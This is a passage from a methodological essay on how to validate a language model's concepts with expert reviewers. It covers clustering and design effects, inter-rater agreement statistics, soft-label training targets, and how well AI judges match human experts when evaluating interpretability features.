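where m is the number of items per prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on items from the same prompt. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 60 stories are worth about 27 independent ones. The interval for a 10% rejection rate widens to roughly 3% to 27%, and a review with no rejections can rule out only rates above about 10%.

The correlation could be higher than 0.3. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times each on 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. At their median correlation of 0.74, the 60 stories would count as only about 15 independent stories. They ran the models at a low temperature, which makes outputs less varied, so stories written at a higher temperature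 might differ more. A pilot with two or three stories per prompt would give a rough estimate of ρ.

The design effect matters only if the researcher wants to generalise to other prompts, which most claims about a model's concept are meant to do. For a claim about those 12 prompts alone, differences between them are not a source of error, and an interval that treats the items as independent would be too wide. The range of 3% to 27% is approximate, because Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual corrections for clustering are unreliable in small samples and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters performed well.

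Three psychologists who judge the same 60 stories produce 180 verdicts, but still on only 60 stories, and a strict psychologist will be strict throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset. It also found that giving separate batches of items to separate groups of raters added variation. Most researchers couldn't recruit even 40 psychologists, but they can have each expert judge every item and limit their conclusions to experts like the ones they recruited.

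### More concepts or more repeats?

For a fixed number of verdicts, new prompts are usually better than more stories from the same prompts. Sixty prompts with one story each would have a design effect of 1. A few repeats are still useful because they help separate a slip from a systematic error and make it possible to estimate ρ. Varying the wording can also help when new material runs out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested models on a fixed set of exam questions. Once it had used every question, averaging over differently worded prompts eventually halved the remaining error.

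The choice is harder for concepts, because each new one needs its own rule and list of hard cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precise average for a given budget. In terms of ρ, it is

R* = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c_new/c_repeat)],

where c_new is the cost of adding a new problem and c_repeat is the cost of one more run. For an expert review, c_new could be the cost of preparing a new concept and c_repeat the cost of one more verdict. If preparing a concept takes four hours of expert time, a verdict takes two minutes and ρ is 0.3, the best number is about 17 examples per concept. If a new prompt for an existing concept takes only two minutes to write, the best number is one or two examples per prompt.

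Colin and colleagues faced the same choice with units in a vision network and decided to test more units with fewer repeats. In their pilot, the score varied least between samples when it was based on all 80 units with one trial on each of ten images (a standard deviation of 0.008). It varied more with 30 units and all their trials (0.014), and most with all 80 units and three trials on a single image each (0.028), although the 30-unit design used more judgements. Their stronger argument is that repeated judgements only make the score for the chosen units more precise, so rating more units is the only way to make the sample more representative of the network.

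That reasoning applies to questions about the model's concepts in general. Seventeen examples give little information about any single concept, because even if the experts accept them all, the true rejection rate could be as high as 16%. A researcher who wants to know about the sunk cost fallacy should have the experts judge only stories about that fallacy, ideally 60 stories from 60 different prompts.

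## What should be done when the experts disagree with one another?

The right response depends on how often the experts disagree and why. Two psychologists can write the rule for the sunk cost fallacy together and still judge the same story differently. If one of them misread the story, that psychologist can correct the verdict. But if they have different concepts of the fallacy, there is no single human concept to compare the model's with, and the researcher has to choose whose verdicts to use.

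### Measuring agreement

Suppose two experts judge 100 examples, with these results:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Expert A rejects | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. However, both accept most examples, so they would often agree even if neither read them. If A accepted 82% at random and B accepted 78% at random, both would accept 0.82 × 0.78 = 64% of the examples and both would reject 0.18 × 0.22 = 4%, so they would agree about 68% of the time. Kappa, which DeGrave and colleagues used to compare dermatologists with classifiers, measures how far the experts got from there towards perfect agreement:

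κ = (0.80 − 0.679)/(1 − 0.679) ≈ 0.38.

Kappa is low here because the experts often reject different examples. B rejects only 10 of the 18 that A rejects. Rejections are the main evidence in a review of a model's concept, so the disagreement is more serious than 80% agreement suggests.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If both experts had accepted 40 examples, both had rejected 40, and each had accepted 10 that the other rejected, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. This makes kappas from reviews with different mixes hard to compare, so researchers should also publish the full table.

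For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the items. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if some of them skip items, and on an ordered scale it can count a large difference as worse than a small one. For the two experts above, it also comes to 0.38. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, had seven people with teaching experience judge whether pupils' exam answers contained a given idea fully, partly or not at all. Alpha was between 0.67 and 0.73 in all three subject areas, which the researchers considered acceptable.

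### Why the model needs to supply non-instances

A researcher can also calculate kappa between an expert and the model, by treating every item the model made as an instance as one that it accepts. But if the model made only instances, this kappa will be zero whatever the expert thinks. Let e be the share of examples that the expert accepts. The model accepts everything, so the two agree on exactly those examples, and pₒ = e. The agreement expected by chance is the same:

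pₑ = 1 × e + 0 × (1 − e) = e, so κ = (e − e)/(1 − e) = 0.

An expert who accepts 95 of 100 examples gets the same kappa as one who accepts 5. If the expert accepts all of them, the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

Including non-instances solves this problem. Suppose an expert accepts 54 of 60 model-made instances and 2 of 20 model-made non-instances. The expert and the model then agree on 72 of the 80 items, or 90%. Agreement by chance would be 60%, so kappa is 0.75. Near-boundary pairs also contain both kinds of item, but they are harder by design, so kappa should be calculated separately for them.

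### Why experts disagree

Even professionals often disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they checked. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) repeats a common distinction between random variation, which people can't entirely avoid, and systematic disagreement, which comes from the items or the raters.

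Random mistakes alone would rarely explain a 20% disagreement rate. If two experts had the same concept and each gave the wrong verdict on 5% of items at random, they would disagree on about 9.5%. For them to disagree on 20%, each would have to make mistakes on about 11% of items. Experts who made that many random mistakes would also contradict their own earlier verdicts on about 20% of repeated items, so a researcher can test this explanation by hiding 20 or 30 repeats in the review.

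Vague instructions can make careful people disagree. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners who build software with language models judged lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, but one thought a company mentioned only as "#Nike" should be left off the list, while another wanted it listed as "Nike". A clearer instruction would settle this kind of disagreement.

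Other cases are borderline under any reasonable rule, such as the student who no longer wants her degree but has only one term left. These disagreements involve a few items, and an expert may judge the same item differently a second time.

Rival schools produce a different pattern, in which the same experts take the same sides on item after item. Some poets insist that a haiku in English has 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and others accept shorter poems. Each group will judge consistently, and judging more carefully will not make them agree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people judging gang-related tweets about their own communities drew on their experience and reached different verdicts from graduate students.

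Finally, experts may change their criteria as they judge, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two of their participants at first rejected any list that contained a word other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included such words, they wanted to accept lists made up mostly of proper nouns. One of the two also twice rejected a list that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier verdicts. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people kept adapting them to the model's output.

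This finding complicates the advice to write the rule before seeing any examples. Experts probably can't foresee every kind of case, so they should judge a pilot batch, revise the rule, and then judge everything under the final version, including the pilot items. But a revision from "all" to "most" may lower the standard to fit the model's usual output, which would hide the mismatch the review is supposed to find. To guard against this, the pilot can include human-made examples, and experts can allow only those revisions that the human-made examples would also justify. The participants in this study were also deciding what they wanted from a product, so experts judging an established concept may change their criteria less.

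### How much ordinary concepts vary

People can have different concepts without noticing, even for common words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person answered the same 36 questions twice, all about one animal or politician.

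People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people chosen at random agreed with each other only 50% of the time. If everyone had the same concept and their answers varied only at random, people would have agreed with one another about as often as with themselves. The researchers grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that adds a group only when the data justify it. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. They concluded that even a common noun has at least 10 to 30 conceptual variants in the population, using a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

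In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether each animal or politician had certain qualities, and the numbers were similar. Participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided on whether seals are graceful.

People with different variants of a concept may still apply it to the same things. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, for example, may pick out exactly the same birds as finches. The study therefore shows that people's concepts of a finch vary, but not how often they would disagree about whether something is a finch. Training might also make experts' concepts more alike than those of the study's lay participants.

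The participants also overestimated how many others shared their views, typically expecting about two-thirds of people to give their answer even when almost nobody did. It is therefore better to ask a second expert than to rely on the first one's assurance that any colleague would agree.

### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

Raters may agree that something is wrong but disagree about why. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), twelve language models solved school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 inspected the solutions, and native speakers judged 179 of them. The speakers and Claude agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right (κ = 0.93).

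The speakers also decided whether, in each of the 142 answers they judged wrong, the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The speakers and the inspector agreed on only 51% of these answers, compared with 46% expected by chance (kappa = 0.09).

Such a low kappa could mean that nobody can apply the category consistently, or that the inspector applied it differently from people. Beesetty therefore had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 answers. The second group found 21 of them unclear. On the rest, the two groups of speakers agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while neither group's kappa with the inspector was above 0.09. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the low agreement was due to the inspector.

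Most of the apparent difference in judgment between the inspector and the speakers came from their instructions. The inspector had worked from a broader definition and had no example to follow. When Beesetty gave the same model the speakers' instructions, its kappa with the second group rose to 0.64 on the answers that both found clear.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty test items. In the Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems, the translation left out that certain puppies had spots, which changed the correct answer from 89% to 11%. Models that solved the problem as written were marked wrong. The inspector usually classified these as cases of a dropped detail, but the speakers usually did not. Beesetty found the error by reading the items that the speakers and the inspector disagreed on most.

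A review of generated examples should report a separate kappa for the experts' reasons for rejection. If two psychologists reject the same story, one because they think it breaks the rule for sunk cost and the other because they think it gets a figure wrong, they agree on the verdict but not on whether the story is evidence of a concept mismatch.

### Experts' agreement with one another as a benchmark

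Beesetty's second group of speakers made it possible to interpret the inspector's score. A kappa of 0.4 between a model and an expert would be poor if two experts agreed at 0.9, but good if they agreed at 0.4. A review should therefore compare model–expert agreement with expert–expert agreement, using the same items and statistic. It should also compare the model with one expert at a time, because a panel's majority verdict contains fewer slips than any single expert's verdicts.

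Kim and colleagues compared automatic scores for short exam answers with human scores, and reported the agreement between pairs of human scorers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

| Type of question | Two human scorers | Model and human scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Informational texts | 0.79 | 0.68 |
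| Literature | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The model was only 0.11 behind the human scorers on informational texts but 0.31 behind them on literature, even though its own scores for the two kinds of reading question were fairly similar, at 0.68 and 0.60. People agreed less about the informational texts, so a lower score was to be expected there. The literature result is less certain because it comes from only two questions.

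A model can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. Suppose two experts have the same concept and each makes mistakes on 11% of items. They would agree with each other about 80% of the time, but a model with the same concept and no mistakes would agree with each of them 89% of the time. On one of the reading questions, a Llama model trained on human scores reached a kappa of 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 between the two human scorers.

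It also matters which examples the model and the experts disagree on. In the earlier table, A and B disagree on 20 examples. Suppose the model also disagrees with A on 20. If these are the same 20, the model agrees with B on them, and its concept may be no stranger than B's. If they are among the 80 on which A and B agree, the model disagrees with both experts, which is much stronger evidence of a mismatch. A report of the review should therefore count the model-generated examples that all the experts rejected separately from those on which the experts disagreed.

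The benchmark is useless if the experts barely agree, because almost any model could match them. In that case, the experts should clarify the concept or split it into narrower ones before anyone tests a model on it.

### Turning a split into a training target

Suppose five psychologists read the story of the student with one term left, and three call it an instance of the sunk cost fallacy while two don't. To train a model on their verdicts, a developer has to turn this split into a target for p, the probability that the model assigns to "instance".

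The usual method is majority vote, which counts the story as an instance and ignores the two dissenters. The training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is then −log p, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1. A soft target instead preserves the split:

L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

The slope of this loss is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4p, or p = 0.6. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at 0.6.

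| Model's probability of "instance" | Loss with the soft target | Loss with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

Majority vote treats a 3–2 split exactly like a unanimous verdict, so it rewards the model for being almost certain about a story that divided the experts. The soft target penalises that certainty heavily.

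Majority vote is the better choice if the experts share a concept and disagree only because of slips. If each of five experts slips on 11% of items, their majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. Even a 3–2 majority will be right about 89% of the time, assuming that instances and non-instances are equally common. A soft target of 0.6 would then train the model to place too little confidence in the majority's label.

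Discussion can also help with slips and vague instructions. An expert who misread the story will probably change the verdict once a colleague points out the mistake, and discussion will reveal any misunderstanding about the rule. The experts should record their verdicts independently first, because kappa requires independent verdicts. Discussion is less suitable for disagreements between rival schools, because an apparent consensus may only mean that the most senior person prevailed. Gordon and colleagues expect much of the disagreement about questions such as what counts as harassment to remain however clear the instructions are.

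### When soft targets help

Soft targets suit real borderline cases, where the experts' disagreement is information about the concept. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people have good reason to disagree, the spread of their verdicts is the correct target rather than noise around a single answer. They compared soft targets with majority vote on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and what an ambiguous photograph shows.

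Soft targets raised accuracy on the first task from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no clear difference on the other two. On all three, they brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of human verdicts, reducing the gap by 13% to 32%. The researchers give 32% as the average, but their results table shows a reduction that large only for the photographs. The models were also better at expressing uncertainty about items on which people had disagreed.

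Label smoothing could also make a model less confident without extra verdicts. It mixes the same fixed amount of uncertainty into the majority's answer for every item, so it doesn't help the model learn which items are more uncertain. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared smoothing with soft targets on the sentence task, using 3,113 items each judged by 100 people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the people's was 0.64 with soft targets, but no more than 0.49 with any amount of smoothing, about the same as with majority vote.

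Kohli also tested how many raters a soft target needs. About 10 per item gave most of the improvement in matching the spread of verdicts, but ranking items by how much people disagreed about them took 20 to 50. Few reviews could recruit that many specialists. If three of five experts accept a story, the share of similar experts who would accept it could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

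Small panels can still be useful, because a model learns from many items and errors in individual targets partly cancel out. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws one of the recorded verdicts at random each time training returns to an item. On average, this optimises the same objective as a soft target. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) says the simplest version is to enter every verdict as a separate training example. It also describes a large 2025 comparison in which separate examples and soft targets both did better than more complex methods.

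Soft targets may appear to help partly because people judge the old data again, which also corrects mistakes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by first replacing the original answers with the new majority answers, then replacing those with soft targets. On a collection with many ambiguous images, the second step added another 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy for every model and group of images. The benefit was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, which people rarely disagree about.

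Soft targets don't always improve decisions. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), majority-style targets gave the highest F1, while soft targets matched the raters' uncertainty better. In Kohli's experiment, the model trained on majority votes was better calibrated than the one trained on soft targets when both were scored against majority verdicts, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.098. That scoring method counts a model as underconfident if it gives a probability of 62% when 62 out of 100 people agree. The choice of target therefore depends on what the model is for. A model that sorts stories into two piles only has to choose the right pile, but one that refers doubtful stories to a psychologist must also identify which stories are doubtful.

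### Keeping the experts separate

A soft target poorly summarises a dispute between rival schools. If three poets accept a short modern haiku and two traditionalists reject it, the target is 0.6, yet all five may be certain of their judgments. A model trained on that target would predict the panel's vote well but would be of little use to either group. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, criticises majority vote more strongly, because voting treats the minority's view as noise.

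Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead trained a model with a separate output for each rater. Most of the network is shared and learns from all the raters' verdicts, while each rater's small final layer learns only from the items that person judged. The model then predicts each rater's verdict on a new item, and the developer can combine the predictions or keep them separate.

The researchers trained one model to predict how each of 18 people would judge social media posts for hate speech, using 27,665 posts with about three verdicts each. The majority of the model's 18 predictions matched the actual majority verdict better than a model trained on the majority vote did, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3. Training a separate model for each person did worse, at 53.5, probably because some people had judged too few posts. The spread of the predicted verdicts also tracked real disagreement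 better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

For emotions in online comments, where 82 people had given verdicts, separate outputs did better than majority vote for only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 verdicts each, separate outputs did better for four of the six, although the differences were small. An expert who spent two minutes on each item would need more than 33 hours to give 1,000 verdicts.

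More recent language models may need far fewer verdicts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest that scored systems both on soft targets and on predicting individual raters' verdicts. For this contest, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted a language model with examples of a rater's past verdicts and asked it to predict new ones. The predictions were effective, and combining them gave competitive soft targets. Grouping raters who tend to agree, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does, can also reduce the number of verdicts needed. For the haiku panel, this would mean one output for each school rather than one for each poet.

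If a model can predict each expert's verdict, developers can choose whose verdicts determine the result. Gordon and colleagues built a system in which the developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system picks people who fit that description from those who judged the training data, predicts how each would judge the new item, and combines their predicted verdicts. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition so that the result doesn't depend on one draw. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

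Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to choose juries for deciding whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries drawn from the original dataset's pool would have had. The change in membership altered 14% of the decisions. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard model, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

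The 14% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed answer to compare them with. The jury's votes are also predictions, and the real people might judge a new kind of comment differently. The main advantage of a jury is that it makes the choice of raters visible. The editor of a traditional haiku magazine could fill the jury with poets who count syllables, and a reader who disagreed could see that choice and object to it.

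## Can AI judges do the experts' work?

An interpretability researcher takes about a minute to judge one feature. At that rate, a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which is small by current standards, would take one expert about seven weeks of full-time work. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained, with 34 million features, would take more than 280 years.

Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions and to score them, so an error that both models make can go unnoticed. If a feature responds to unrelated texts, the first model may propose a vague theme and the second may accept it. Adding another AI judge doesn't necessarily help. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate how well each feature's activating examples fitted together, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. The judges agreed fairly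 well, but some of that agreement could come from shared errors.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a way to get more use out of a few human verdicts. They used all 16,384 features of an autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Three language models had described every feature, and each description had three automatic scores. Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience then sorted features into five categories.

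| Category | What the expert finds | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions capture what the activating examples share | Nothing |
| Missed syntax | They omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | The descriptions |
| Missed context | They omit a shared topic, field or tone | The descriptions |
| Noisy activation | The activating examples have no pattern in common | The feature |
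| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary line | The features |

The categories separate problems that a better description would solve from those that require a better autoencoder. Some problems are visible only when an expert compares two features. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, so scoring them one at a time would not have revealed the arbitrary split.

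Each expert spent about two hours and gave 138 to 168 verdicts, some on pairs of features and some on single features. The system chose the items to show, starting with typical ones from 20 or 30 groups of similar items. A classifier then learned to predict the expert's verdicts, and the system showed the items with the least certain predictions. Finally, it showed items for which this classifier made a confident prediction but two classifiers of other kinds made a different one. When the expert was satisfied, the first classifier assigned categories to all the remaining features.

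This last step spreads a few verdicts over many features. Each expert had put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, about 0.6% of the total. For one expert, two verdicts of "missed context" became 731. Another expert's six verdicts of "missed syntax" became 1,187, while a colleague's three became only 70.

The classifier also had much less information than the experts. It used 11 numbers per feature, or 8 per pair, rather than the activating examples themselves. These numbers included how strongly the feature responded and how closely the three descriptions agreed. For single features, they also included the automatic scores, so the spread verdicts depended partly on the scores that the experts were meant to check.

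### How good were the verdicts?

To evaluate the verdicts, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category by hand. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
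| One expert, manual and spread verdicts | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts together | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts together | 0.62 |
| One expert, manual verdicts only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, spread verdicts only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The three experts' combined macro-F1 of 0.62 measures only manual verdicts, because the reference set contains only features that one of the three had judged by hand. It therefore doesn't show how well three experts with a classifier can sort all 16,384 features. The score is about the same as for one expert's manual verdicts. Adding colleagues helped mainly by replacing spread verdicts with manual ones, for a net gain of 158 correct verdicts across the three sessions. Majority voting was possible for only 33 features and added 9 correct verdicts.

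The quality of the verdicts on the other 16,151 features is unknown. The score for spread verdicts may be too pessimistic, because the system selected many difficult features for the experts to review. Even so, the score gives little reason to trust the classifier's verdict on any particular feature.

The reference set has its own weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors judged the 233 features separately, without seeing the experts' verdicts, and the author then decided the final answers after consulting the model's written reasons. A language model therefore helped set the standard used to compare human oversight with automation. Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may also just be disagreements with the author. The experts disagreed among themselves too, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.66, mainly because some were stricter than others about when a feature was noisy rather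 than well explained. These kappas are probably imprecise, because each pair of experts had only 16 to 25 features that both had put into a final category by hand.

The kinds of error are more informative than the overall scores. The automatic scores alone identified only 10% of the noisy features and rated 58% of them as well explained. Individual experts, even with spreading, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but they recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the automatic scores. For someone who plans to rely on the descriptions, wrongly rejecting a good feature is usually a smaller problem than trusting a noisy one.

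### Reading the machine's answer first

Two of the experts studied the activating examples before reading the phrases that the three descriptions shared. The third read the phrases first. For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing", and this expert found few matches in the examples and rejected the descriptions. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the examples did express the idea in wording such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict. The same expert reversed two more verdicts in this way.

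Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend that systems show the evidence first. Three reversals by one person are weak support, and the other two experts may have differed in other ways, but the recommendation takes almost no effort to follow.

### Matching text to a description

AI judges do much better when the task is to decide whether a text fits a description. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied language models that send each token to a few of many small internal networks, called "experts". The researchers wrote descriptions of what each network handles, and two people and an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether 150 passages matched them. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of passages (κ = 0.49), and the judge agreed with people on 86% (κ = 0.60). The difference is within the margin of error, so the judge agreed with people about as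 often as they agreed with each other.

This agreement is only about what the descriptions mean. A person and an AI judge can read a description the same way and both be misled about the network. When the judge used the descriptions to predict which passages the networks in the same model would handle, the average F1 was only about 0.49, compared with 0.26 for always answering yes.

Other comparisons also favour the AI judges on this kind of task. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English each made 450 predictions about when features would be active, and GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The features' overall scores agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people who had built a training system whether 54 hypotheses about it were clear enough to apply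 to new examples, which doesn't test whether the hypotheses are correct. For hypotheses based on features, automatic scores predicted these people's answers with 85% to 90% accuracy.

An intruder test doesn't use descriptions, so it avoids the risk that the writer and the scorer of a description make the same mistake. The judge sees several texts, all but one of which activate a feature, and picks the one that doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave this test for 56 features to people, who were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the test on the same features and concluded that it was not relying on convoluted patterns that people couldn't see.

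An AI judge could therefore use intruder tests to find features whose examples have nothing in common, which automatic scores often failed to do in *DECODE*. But passing the test shows only that the examples share something. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in the top sentences for random directions, so such directions might pass too.

### Judging a specialist concept

None of these tasks required specialist knowledge. When a task does, an AI judge may agree more with lay people than with experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an AI judge's preferences with those of lay users and of experts in dietetics and mental health. The judge agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, significantly more often than with the experts. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts and lowered its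 agreement with the lay users to 76%, but it still agreed more with the lay users. A researcher who had validated this judge against lay users would therefore have overestimated how well it could replace a dietitian.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) directly compares expert and AI judgments of features. Three psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid, first independently and then in discussion until they agreed. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, judged the same candidates.

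| | Psychologists accept | Psychologists reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejects | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model found 103 of the 138 valid features, or 75%, which the paper presents as support for using it as an aid. However, only 36% of the features it accepted were valid, so using it in place of the psychologists would have produced a mostly invalid list. Kappa for the whole table is about 0.31. Using the model as a first filter would have left the psychologists with 60% fewer candidates to review, but it would also have removed a quarter of the valid features.

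Agreement also tends to fall when a judgment depends on inferring what a speaker meant but didn't say. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one interpretation was that the interviewer was astonished. The raters gave it 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because nobody had said so explicitly. Another interpretation turned a vague remark about being a maths teacher into a description of extensive experience. The raters gave it 2.22, and Claude gave it 5.

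The judge did agree with the people on which two of the five models that wrote the interpretations were weakest. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using AI judges to eliminate poor models, not to choose among good ones. Even that advice is tentative, because the study covered only five models and used a judge from 2024.

Borderline cases cause similar trouble. In the study of pupils' exam answers by Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *DECODE*), three AI models and seven human raters looked for the given ideas in the answers. In science, the models' weighted kappa with the human majority was about 0.9. In literature, it was only about 0.5 for two of the three models, although the human raters agreed with one another nearly as well as in science. In every subject, the models were much better at recognising answers without the idea than those with part of it.

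### Agreement that any lenient judge could reach

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had 12 people with a software background judge 24 explanations of why a program had failed. Three AI judges agreed with them on average 86% of the time about whether an explanation identified the problem, 74% about whether it was clear, 88% about whether it suggested a useful next step, and 58% about its brevity. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that AI judges are reliable for the first three criteria but need calibration for brevity.

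But the human reviewers had passed most of the explanations. They accepted 91% as identifying the problem, so a judge that passed everything unread would have agreed with them 91% of the time on that criterion. Passing everything would have equalled or beaten the AI judges' average agreement on all four criteria. On the usefulness of the next step, one judge did pass everything, and it had the highest agreement of the three. These figures provide almost no evidence that the judges can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

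Low agreement among experts can also make an AI judge look better than it is. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing pairs of research reports matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the comparison covered only ten pairs of reports.

### Giving the judge the experts' rule

AI judges do better on specialist subjects when experts have already written the grading criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote detailed criteria for professional tasks, and judges decided whether each answer met each criterion. Over 101 tasks, two AI judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, close to the 0.59 the experts had with each other. A third AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 0.54, so researchers have to check each judge separately.

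Giving AI judges a correct answer to compare with can serve the same purpose. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used small networks built from known programs, so the researchers knew what each part did. AI judges compared proposed explanations with the true ones. Their agreement with human raters (kappa) was 0.76 for explanations of single parts and 0.80 for explanations of the whole task, compared with 0.83 and 0.96 between two people. The researchers used two AI judges and kept the lower score to be cautious. They used human ratings to assess whether a planned experiment would test a hypothesis, a question that had no correct answer to compare with.

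Features in ordinary models don't come with true descriptions, but experts can write the rule for a concept such as the sunk cost fallacy. This seems to help because models in Rein and colleagues' work on mental health replies could usually apply a clinician's criterion when they saw it, but often didn't use it on their own.

A judge's stated score may also leave out information that the model has. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) trained simple predictors on a few dozen internal features of two AI judges. In seven of eight cases, the predictors matched experts' ratings of summaries better than the judges' own scores did. On fluency, the judges' scores tended to be higher when the experts' were lower. The predictors need expert ratings for training, so they help diagnose a judge but can't remove the need for experts.

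### A workable division of labour

An AI judge can apply the experts' written rule and list of hard cases to the whole collection. Two judges from different developers are better than one, because experts can start with the cases where the judges disagree. Intruder tests can remove features with no visible pattern before anyone reads a description.

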